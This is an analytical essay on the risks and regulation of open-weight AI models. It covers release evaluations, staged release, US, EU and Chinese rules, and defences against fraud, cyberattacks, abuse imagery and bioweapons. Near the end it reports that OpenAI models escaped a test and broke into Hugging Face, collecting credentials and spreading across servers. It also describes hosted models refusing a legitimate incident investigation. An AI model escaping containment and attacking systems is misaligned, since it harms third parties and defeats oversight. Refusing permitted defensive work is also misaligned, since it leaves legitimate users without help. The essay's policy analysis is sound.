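A developer tests a model at one point in time, but the weights remain available afterwards, and people keep improving the software they use with them. In the hacking tests, many of gpt-oss's failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. These problems have little to do with hacking, and better agent software, which keeps track of a plan and divides the work into parts, might correct some of them.

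Wallace and colleagues looked for such gains, but none of the additional methods they tried improved the hacking scores by more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but on a live system they would probably attract attention. However, the researchers used fairly simple tools, and OpenAI describes the scores as probable lower bounds.

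The alternatives to an open model also improve after its release. By the time better agent software appears, someone has usually published a better model, so an attacker has little reason to keep using the old one. But new agent software can make many open models more dangerous at once, and a method that assesses each model only on its release day would not attribute that increase to any of them.

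Tse and colleagues accept that a comparison at release can't establish how much harm will follow, and suggest defining in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. Once the weights are public, though, a bad result is mainly useful for warning defenders.

Any test before release is also limited in what it can establish. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could at least keep monitoring that model after release, but the developer of an open model with the same uncertain result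 could not.

### From test scores to attacks

Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions as substitutes for steps in making a weapon. A model that answers them well may still give poor help to someone in a laboratory, who has to obtain materials, handle them correctly and notice when something has gone wrong. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack, and that stronger defences may lie at later steps. The gap between gpt-oss's multiple-choice and laboratory-procedure results is consistent with this. But the tests could also underestimate a model, for example if a patient user can correct its mistakes over many conversations.

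In hacking, tests are much closer to real attacks, because researchers can let a model attack a copy of the real software. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 this way on the Firefox browser. The model turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases of the browser. Epoch published this result on 29 October 2026, about two months after Z.ai had planned to release the weights.

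## Regulating the decision to release

Epoch AI's result came too late to affect the release of GLM-5.3. One reply to the objection from open weights is that governments should act before a company releases the weights. They would not need to reach every person who runs the model on private hardware, because all the copies come from that release. The company has an address, staff and paying customers, and a government can order it to test the model, delay the release, or withhold the weights.

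Governments regulate medicines in much the same way. A regulator approves a drug before anyone sells it and does not track each packet after sale. But a regulator can recall a drug that proves dangerous, and nobody can recall weights, which makes the original decision much more important. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a hosted model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. Waiting therefore keeps both options available, though it disadvantages the people who would have used the model in the meantime.

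### Lower thresholds for open weights

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, for Concordia AI and Z.ai, sets out how a company should make this decision. It covers only open-weight models close to the frontier, and asks the developer to consider four things together:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, under what rules and with what oversight. Published weights could end up in a hospital, a bank or a bedroom.
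- Threat source: who or what could cause the harm. An open release reaches every kind of attacker at once, from ordinary users to well-funded teams.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do without its safeguards, including after a well-resourced attacker has trained it further.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example by repairing software quickly or screening DNA orders.

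The danger a release creates depends on environment, threat source and capability. Resilience determines how much of that danger a society can absorb, and a release crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that amount.

An invented example shows why the threshold is lower for open weights. Suppose a test scores hacking ability from 0 to 100, and society can cope with attackers using a model that scores up to 60. A hosted model that scores 75 may still be tolerable if filters and account bans hold most attackers to what they could do with a model scoring 60. Developers can't rely on those safeguards for an open model, and a skilled team might add 10 points by training it further, so the threshold for its score on release is 50. If software makers then learn to repair flaws faster and society can cope with 70, the threshold for open models rises to 60.

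Tse and colleagues give no such numbers and ask for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension, which leaves the developer a lot of discretion. They also do not make clear whose resilience counts. They write as if there were only one receiving society, but published weights become available on the same day to people attacking a well-defended bank and to people attacking a clinic with old booking software.

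The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for modified copies without safeguards | Publishes the weights, with documentation and a way to collect reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take protective measures | Releases in stages or restricts access, for example to a hosted service or approved users |
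| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

The yellow zone changes most for open weights. The developer can't fall back on controls over its service, so a yellow rating in practice means not publishing to everyone yet. The model can later turn green if more testing lowers its estimated risk, if the developer removes some of the dangerous ability, or if defenders have had time to prepare. A model can also turn red after publication, but by then only hosting sites and defenders can do much about it.

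### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. The company held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 while it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400, according to Axios.

The public could also use the model during those two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai was selling access through subscriptions, from $18 a month, and through its programming interface. So the delay only kept people outside the partner programme from modifying the model or running it where Z.ai couldn't see, which is what the objection from open weights is about.

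The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. The company said it had used the two-week delay for additional safety evaluation. In *GLM-5.3*, an article for software developers, Cornelißen (2026) concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. He finds it notable that Z.ai delayed at all, since it usually publishes quickly.

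The licence allows almost any use, including modification and sale. The main exception is that companies that sell access to AI models and have annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides the review's scope and method. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, but none over a small host that advertises having no filters. Z.ai's motive may be partly commercial. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, notes that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

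GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights and takes up 1,508 gigabytes uncompressed. A version compressed to about four bits per weight needs 467 gigabytes, which Cornelißen calculates would just fit on an Apple desktop computer costing a little over €10,000. He thinks the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford such a machine could already have paid for a $20 subscription. However, Z.ai can close a subscriber's account but can't cut off someone running the model on their own computer. Cornelißen acknowledges this difference and adds that it also helps defenders, whose legitimate work commercial models sometimes refuse.

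Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains came from further training, which matters for any system of thresholds. Z.ai gave both models 869 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2 completed 29 within two hours each, and GLM-5.3 completed 105. Z.ai writes that this ability "developed faster than we expected".

The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another well-funded group could have trained them further in the same direction if it had the computing power and could build enough practice tasks. This supports the framework's rule that developers should assess what an attacker could extract from a model as well as what it does at release. It also shows that the rule is hard to follow, since Z.ai did not foresee the result of its own training.

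Governments tested both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but at different stages. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. The joint British and American results on Kimi K3 came out four days before its weights did, because Moonshot first offered the model as a hosted service. A hosted stage lets outsiders test a model before its weights are published, but the testers had no power to stop publication in either case.

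Z.ai also announced the length of its delay in advance. A fixed delay gives defenders a head start, but it is a weaker safeguard than a rule keeping the weights private until the model passes a particular test. Z.ai would presumably have waited longer if the evaluation had gone badly, but it had not said publicly what result would count as bad.

### Thinking Machines and Meta

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, proposes that a developer release a model in stages, choosing at each stage the most open option that the evidence supports. The developer would begin with a small group of users on a hosted service, then offer monitored access to the public, and might eventually publish the weights, though it need not. Between public access and publication, it could let customers fine-tune the model on its own machines. This is riskier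 than ordinary hosted access, but the developer can still monitor customers and cut them off.

Whether the evidence is good enough depends on the model and on the readiness of the people it might harm. A model that is too dangerous to release today could become acceptable once defenders have repaired their software. Thinking Machines notes that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but that each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them.

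Thinking Machines had recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Before the release, it ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned copies of the models to comply with harmful requests. These copies were no more capable in dangerous fields than existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. The fine-tuning test was narrower than OpenAI's for gpt-oss, because Thinking Machines describes removing only the refusals, without extra training in biology or hacking. The company justified the test partly by noting that neither model was at the frontier.

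Thinking Machines says its plan isn't yet a complete release standard. The company has not decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to measure readiness, or what should halt the process. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai leaves these same questions, its hardest, largely to judgement.

Meta publishes some of its models and keeps others hosted. Tse and colleagues cite the second version of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped. In 2025, *Beyond the Binary* criticised Meta for publishing the weights of its most advanced series without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

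*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) discusses a more recent example. During a security test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after the public began using the model. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that a decision to publish is no reason to test less, and that there is a good case for testing more because Meta can't withdraw published weights.

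### European duties

The European Union has made some of these practices compulsory. Its AI Act exempts openly licensed general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate other models. According to Tse and colleagues, the main duties for developers of models with systemic risk are to evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it with cybersecurity measures.

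On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to a report in The Next Web that month, the Commission can inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are strongest before publication and against companies with business in Europe. The prospect of a fine gives such a company a reason to test properly. After publication, the Commission could order European hosts to stop offering a model, but it could not control private copies. A foreign developer with no European customers would also have less reason to fear a fine. And a threshold based on computing power may be slow to reflect a jump like GLM-5.3's, which did not require a new base model.

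### American exemptions

The United States regulates open-weight models more lightly than hosted ones. Its export regulations have long excluded technology and software that the owner has published for anyone to use. The first rule to control the export of model weights, issued in January 2025, applied only to unpublished weights, and the government withdrew it that May. In June 2026 the government could order Anthropic to suspend two hosted models, but the same law is much harder to apply to published weights.

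The federal review of new models follows a similar pattern. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. On 4 August the White House showed leading companies its plan for the tests. The plan covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on American media. Officials may add open models later if their capabilities jump.

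Submission is voluntary, though MacCarthy thinks only in name, because the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. The details stayed secret for months, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in mid-October that the government had still not published the plan, so it was unclear exactly which models it covered. The White House announced a further order and an industry accord on 29 September. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

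The exemption looks backwards from the point of view of misuse, because a company can avoid the review it would otherwise face by giving up control of its model. The exemption does less harm than it might, because the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the frontier when Amazon released it in December. Even if the exemption makes sense for models at that level, it would make much less sense for one at the frontier.

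By September, Sharma writes, the US government was also reportedly weighing trade restrictions on the Chinese developer Moonshot and an order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the treasury secretary had said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. MacCarthy agrees with the industry that open models shouldn't be banned, but he thinks its campaign went too far. He says that opposing a ban doesn't justify exempting open models from safety reviews.

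Sharma adds that a ban on downloading might not be lawful in the United States. The restrictions Congress has passed so far apply to what the government buys and uses. A defence bill in December 2025, for instance, required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. This keeps the Pentagon from relying on DeepSeek but does not stop criminals from using it.

### Chinese rules

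China's policy matters most in practice, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell people who download a model about its risks and their responsibilities. These recommendations cover conduct around a release but do not set a level of capability above which a company must keep the weights private.

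In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warned in August against reading too much into President Xi Jinping's public support for open source. In the same speech, Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Chinese regulations commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally. Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

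On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to models deployed overseas that contain restricted technology, but not to access through a programming interface. They would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Until the final list is ready, companies must register certain exports in advance.

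The proposal is almost the reverse of American policy, because it leaves hosted access alone and controls the transfer of the model. That is the right place to intervene to prevent misuse of published weights, although China's main reasons seem to be national security and competition with the United States. Rules like these might have covered GLM-5.3, whose advances were in these skills, but they can't undo its release. Z.ai's page for the model showed more than 410,000 downloads in one month.

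So far the government has used the process to approve releases. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article, concludes that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can.

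### One releaser is enough

All these policies face the same difficulty. If ten companies can build a dangerous model and nine decide not to publish it, the tenth can still make the capability available to everyone. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They considered a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. In one example, a team of scientists accidentally creates a dangerous virus and has to decide whether to publish the discovery. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic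 person decides for the whole group. As the group grows, it becomes more likely that somebody is optimistic enough to take a harmful action.

In the simplest version, each of n developers independently releases with probability q. The chance that they all hold back is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With ten developers and q = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. So if release is the wrong decision and each of ten developers judges correctly nine times out of ten, at least one would probably still release.

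| Number of developers | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |

With ten developers, each would have to hold back about 99% of the time to keep the chance of any release at 10%. Voluntary policies are unlikely to achieve that, since companies release models to win customers and reputation, not only because they have misjudged the danger.

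Real developers do not decide independently. If they all use the same reliable test, they will tend to hold back together, and the chance of a release will be lower than the formula gives. But once one company publishes, a rival can argue that its own model adds little risk. Further releases would increase the number of dangerous models available, though the first would already have made the capability public.

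Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone than their own estimate suggests. They could discuss the decision with the others, defer to a group decision, or ask themselves why nobody else has gone ahead. A developer about to publish the most capable open model so far could usefully ask that last question. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also point out that the curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If ten authorities each had a veto over a beneficial release, and each wrongly used it one time in ten, they would block the release 65% of the time. A single shared decision avoids both problems if the body making it has good judgement.

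### Whether restriction in one country is futile

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities (Hall, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*). He also questions leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies.

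The formula partly supports his argument. If three of ten equally willing developers are American and the United States stops all three, the chance of a release falls from 65% to 52%. But developers are not equally willing. Suppose two of the ten each have a 50% chance of publishing and the other eight each have a 1% chance. The overall chance is about 77%. Stopping all eight reluctant developers lowers it only to 75%, while stopping just one of the two willing developers lowers it to 54%. A restriction therefore has almost no effect if it applies only to companies that probably would not have published anyway.

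Most developers currently willing to release open weights are Chinese. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) lists models from Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba among the most capable open-weight models. He thinks an American ban would leave the market to China and make the risks worse, so he wants the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars rewarding American companies for open models that meet safety and performance standards. This could give ordinary users a safer choice, and American safety methods might spread to Chinese developers, but criminals could still choose the least safe model available.

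MacCarthy argues that a ban on dangerous open models would do some good. Most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or use them through large cloud companies, and American law can reach both. He compares the ban to gun control, which some people evade but which still improves public safety. The comparison is imperfect because an illegal copy of a model, unlike a gun, can be duplicated any number of times. Copyright infringement, which he also mentions, is a closer comparison. Copyright law has made illegal copying less convenient but has not come near to ending it. A ban with a similar effect on open models would still help against casual offenders.

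Stoica's objection is also weaker if the aim is to delay a capability, because defenders can use the extra months even if somebody eventually publishes. How long the delay lasts depends on who else can build such a model. Few companies can afford to develop a leading system from scratch. Hedlin cites a count of significant AI models developed in 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from France and the United Kingdom. Since one company can develop several of those models, the number of developers is lower.

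Because so few countries are involved, an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the developers that matter. MacCarthy thinks the two governments could cooperate on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, as they already do against child abuse networks. He would require safety tests for both open and hosted models as a condition of access to the American market, which would give China a reason to agree.

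An agreement would have to come before the next dangerous release, because each published model lets more groups produce a more dangerous one. Z.ai created GLM-5.3's hacking ability by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. A group that could never afford to build GLM-5.2 might be able to afford that further training, and a rule aimed only at companies that build models from scratch would not cover that group.

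## Stopping harm after release: images, fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons

Some people will probably get hold of dangerous models whatever rules governments set for release, but societies can still stop many of those people later. A fraudster has to get a message past an email filter and money out of a bank, and someone who wants to make a virus needs materials and a laboratory. Protections at these points are called downstream defences, and they can work whichever model the offender used.

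### Whether safety can be a property of a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that most protection against misuse has to come from outside the model. Their first example in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful file or web page. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, but nothing in that text is malicious. The harm is in the linked page, which the fraudster never has to show the model, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

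A nurse and a fraudster might ask a model for the same warm message to an elderly patient. Whether the answer is harmful depends on the user's situation, and the user decides how much of that the model sees. Better training can't solve this, because the request doesn't contain the facts the model would need. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this problem from jailbreaks, which they think developers might eventually fix. They conclude that open and hosted release might not differ much in safety.

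They do see one advantage in hosted models. A company can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and may notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single request. This is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, though in 2024 they knew of little reliable evidence on how well companies did it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever the user does with them, and they want developers to train models to refuse such requests. Their original example was sexual images of adults made without consent, which they replaced after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think that refusing to generate any nude images is a reasonable tradeoff, because it inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write emails would.

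Their correction brings them quite close to their critic Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), O'Keefe accepts several of their points but objects to general statements that rule out one kind of measure. He thinks some interventions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that choosing between them takes skill and careful thought.

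Both sides allow for measures inside and outside the model, so they differ mainly over which should come first. That depends on how much legitimate use a measure inside the model would sacrifice. For phishing, it would sacrifice nearly all legitimate use, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor. They made a similar claim about biology, writing that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a terrorist. Certainty may require that, but the filtering experiments of O'Brien and colleagues removed much of a model's hazardous biology knowledge with no overall loss on tests of other subjects. A measure that sacrifices so little legitimate use can be worth taking even if it doesn't stop everyone, which supports O'Keefe.

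### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan developed their position in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They define resilience as the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that restricting access to models is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the restriction fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it will have no other defenses ready.

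In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan announced a non-profit research organisation to work on these questions. Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) calls alignment only one part of a broad set of defences and says that resilience, the most neglected part, "must become central". They consider AI transformative and expect very capable models to remain widely available, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how fast the technology improves.

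That last view complicates the case for resilience, because the slow organisations include those that have to defend themselves. A clinic needs a budget, a contractor and a free weekend to replace its booking software, while a criminal can start using a new model on the day he downloads it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They argue that governments should pay for the preparation, but call the American record so far underwhelming. Resilience requires legislators, several agencies and thousands of local bodies to cooperate, whereas a single order may be enough to restrict a company, as happened to Anthropic in June.

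Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, reaches a similar conclusion, though she starts out more worried. She agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people will attempt them. But she argues that the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly, so keeping it from everyone would take ever more intrusive controls. She calls the time before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and would delay release modestly to lengthen it if defenders use the time.

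*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three stages at which these measures can act, avoidance, defence and remedy, using phishing against a company as an example. Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance by keeping staff contact details private or by punishing offenders. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, through staff training or a rule that a colleague must approve access to sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief who sells the files can't be sure which are genuine.

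How much each stage can do depends on the type of harm. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. Success against fraud is therefore weak evidence that we can stop biological weapons.

### Sexual images of children

Downstream defences are weakest against AI-generated sexual images of children, because making the image is itself the harm. Removing it from the internet afterwards can spare a victim further distress but doesn't undo the abuse.

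The best evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation legally permitted to view child sexual abuse material in order to get it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. That was 14% more than the year before, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw.

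The jump from 13 videos partly reflects how the foundation finds them. Its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the total depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available during 2025. Open models are therefore a likely cause of the growth, though the figures don't show which model produced each video. AI material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery the foundation handles.

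AI-generated images often have real victims. Offenders adapt models using photographs of actual abuse, and the foundation's analysts sometimes recognise an image as artificial only because they know the child and that the event never happened. In December 2025 they found 202 models made for this purpose on one dark-web forum, some of which imitated identified victims.

Removing these models from public sites achieves less than removing images does. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, offenders can share the files privately and use them offline on ordinary computers. Lawmakers have therefore begun to target the models directly. A British bill that was close to becoming law in March 2026 would make it a crime to create, possess or supply an AI model for generating child abuse images. The government has also moved to let authorised bodies, including the foundation, test models for this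 danger before release.

No US federal law explicitly bans such generators. One US district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse material, but not its production. The European Union was still negotiating its rules in March.

A ban on possessing the tool gives police grounds to act before any image exists, which is when this harm should be stopped. But police still need a reason to search a particular person's computer, and they will rarely have one if that person works offline and shares nothing.

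Measures inside the model are therefore more valuable against abuse images than against fraud. Trained refusals do little in an open model because users can remove them. A developer could also leave all sexual images out of the training data, though this would inconvenience some adults who want lawful images. It would stop offenders who rely on what the model can do when they download it. Determined offenders could still train the model on abuse material they already have, and none of the defences that remain after release comes close to stopping them.

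### Fraud

For most fraud, the payment is the last chance to prevent the loss. Before that, an email filter may stop the message, or the recipient may get suspicious. Even after the payment, a bank can sometimes recover the money or refund the customer.

It is hard to say how much fraud involves open models, because the victim and the bank see a message and a payment, and neither shows which model wrote the text. Language models probably make fraud easier. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that models could use public information about a person to write a persuasive phishing email tailored to them. Fraudsters can choose from thousands of uncensored derivatives on Hugging Face, but the number available doesn't show how much more money they make by using one.

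Email filters work fairly well against phishing because they can check the sender, the attachment and the address behind the link instead of relying on the wording. Narayanan and Kapoor consider scanners and lists of known malicious addresses the best defence, whether a person or a model wrote the email. Once one customer reports a bad address, the company that runs the filter can block it for all its customers. Email companies therefore keep a central control over fraud that developers lose when they release a model's weights.

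Suppose fraudsters send a million emails, a filter stops 99% of them, and one in every thousand people who receive one loses $500. The filter lets 10,000 emails through, and ten people lose a total of $5,000. If a new model makes the emails twice as convincing, the loss doubles to $10,000, and a filter that stops 99.5% brings it back to $5,000. If the fraudsters use the model to send ten times as many emails instead, the filter has to stop 99.9% to keep the loss at $5,000.

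Banks and email companies can see such changes in their own figures and respond before losses become enormous. Nobody has to predict exactly what a model will make possible, because a mistake shows up quickly and causes limited losses.

This works less well where there is no filter. Once the elderly patient phones a number and reads out his bank details, the email company can't protect him, and only his bank can still help. The defences also cost money, which is mostly paid by people other than the developers who profit from the models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society. They think developers ought to bear some of it, but see no legal means of making them do so. Some of the burden is not financial, since people can no longer take realism as a sign that a photograph or video is genuine.

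### Cyberattacks

Software makers can prevent a cyberattack by fixing the flaw it would exploit, but only if users install the fix in time. If they don't, staff may still detect the intruder and limit how far the attack spreads. Bernardi and colleagues list spare systems, rapid repair plans and compensation among the remedies for attacks on infrastructure. A clinic with good backups can restore files locked in an attack, but it can't make stolen patient records private again.

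Attackers have already begun to use AI. According to a 2026 review of AI and cybersecurity by Aspen Digital, Google's threat intelligence group found an attacker in May with a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google's researchers believe the attacker developed it with AI, and they prevented the attack. Two months later, the security firm Sysdig reported what it assessed as the first documented case of ransomware (an attack that locks a victim's files for ransom) run from start to finish by an AI agent. At one point, the agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds without human direction.

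Aspen Digital does not identify an open-weight model in either case, but it reports that a researcher has used the open model Kimi K3 to find new flaws in real software. This report and AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 are strong evidence that open models are useful for attacks. They are weaker evidence that criminals have already done much damage with them, though criminals have little reason to disclose which model they used.

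Patching is the main defence, but it is slow. Anthropic and its partners used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Aspen Digital, the scan found 23,019 possible flaws, of which reviewers had confirmed 1,587 as serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported roughly 530 of these to the projects, and maintainers had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough.

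That count came only weeks after Anthropic announced the model, so the share of repaired flaws has probably risen since. But it suggests that repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, because someone has to check each report, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and persuade every user to install it.

Attackers now first use a flaw less than a day after its public disclosure, on average, according to one tracking service that Aspen Digital cites. For flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to exploit, the median time to a complete fix has risen from 32 days to 43. These figures cover different sets of flaws, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how long organisations are exposed, but it suggests that attackers can know about a weakness for weeks before the clinic repairs it. The months that defenders gain from the capability lag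 are of little use if repairs take this long every time.

Earlier experience gives some grounds for optimism. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free automatic tools have found flaws at superhuman scale for years and have helped defenders more than attackers. The essay also admits that attackers briefly had the advantage when the internet arrived, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

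*Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives one reason AI might not repeat the happier part of this history. The most powerful models can be expensive to run for long periods. A defender has to check every system it owns and may not be able to afford that, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising weakness. Cheaper open models reduce this problem for defenders, but they also lower attackers' costs.

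Governments can help defenders who lack money and staff. The US cybersecurity agency has told federal departments to give priority to repairing flaws that attackers already exploit, that are exposed to the internet, or that an attacker can exploit automatically and with serious effects. In July the US government announced a clearing house to coordinate reports of flaws, though it has said little about how it will choose which organisations to help. Aspen Digital criticises Washington for putting more effort into restricting models than into helping the operators of critical services. It also warns that giving operators models is not enough, because many have nobody who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

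### The break-in at Hugging Face

Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face discovered when an intruder broke into its systems in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, including decoys, and wanted AI agents to do most of the reading.

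Staff first sent the material to leading hosted models, which Hall describes as American. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

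According to Aspen Digital, OpenAI revealed five days after the disclosure that its own models had escaped from a test and carried out the attack. Nobody had meant them to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in was not misuse, and the models were not open. But the investigation fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well, because a request that contains attack code looks the same whether the sender is planning a break-in or investigating one.

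Hugging Face says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises organisations to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. This is sound advice for a company with its own servers and AI specialists, but most clinics have neither. Hosted providers could reduce the problem by approving trusted investigators in advance. A Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed said some providers already give defensive researchers special access, though academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

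The model that helped was also some months behind the frontier, but it was still good enough to read the logs. The case therefore supports giving defenders access to capable open models, but it doesn't show that developers should publish the weights of the most dangerous ones.

### Biological weapons

A biological attack can be stopped at more stages than the other three harms can. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that the relevant information was already on the internet and that the hard parts came later: getting materials, working with a dangerous organism safely, and spreading it. In their 2026 essay with the Knight Institute, they accept that AI may lower some of the information barriers, but they still rely on these later steps for protection.

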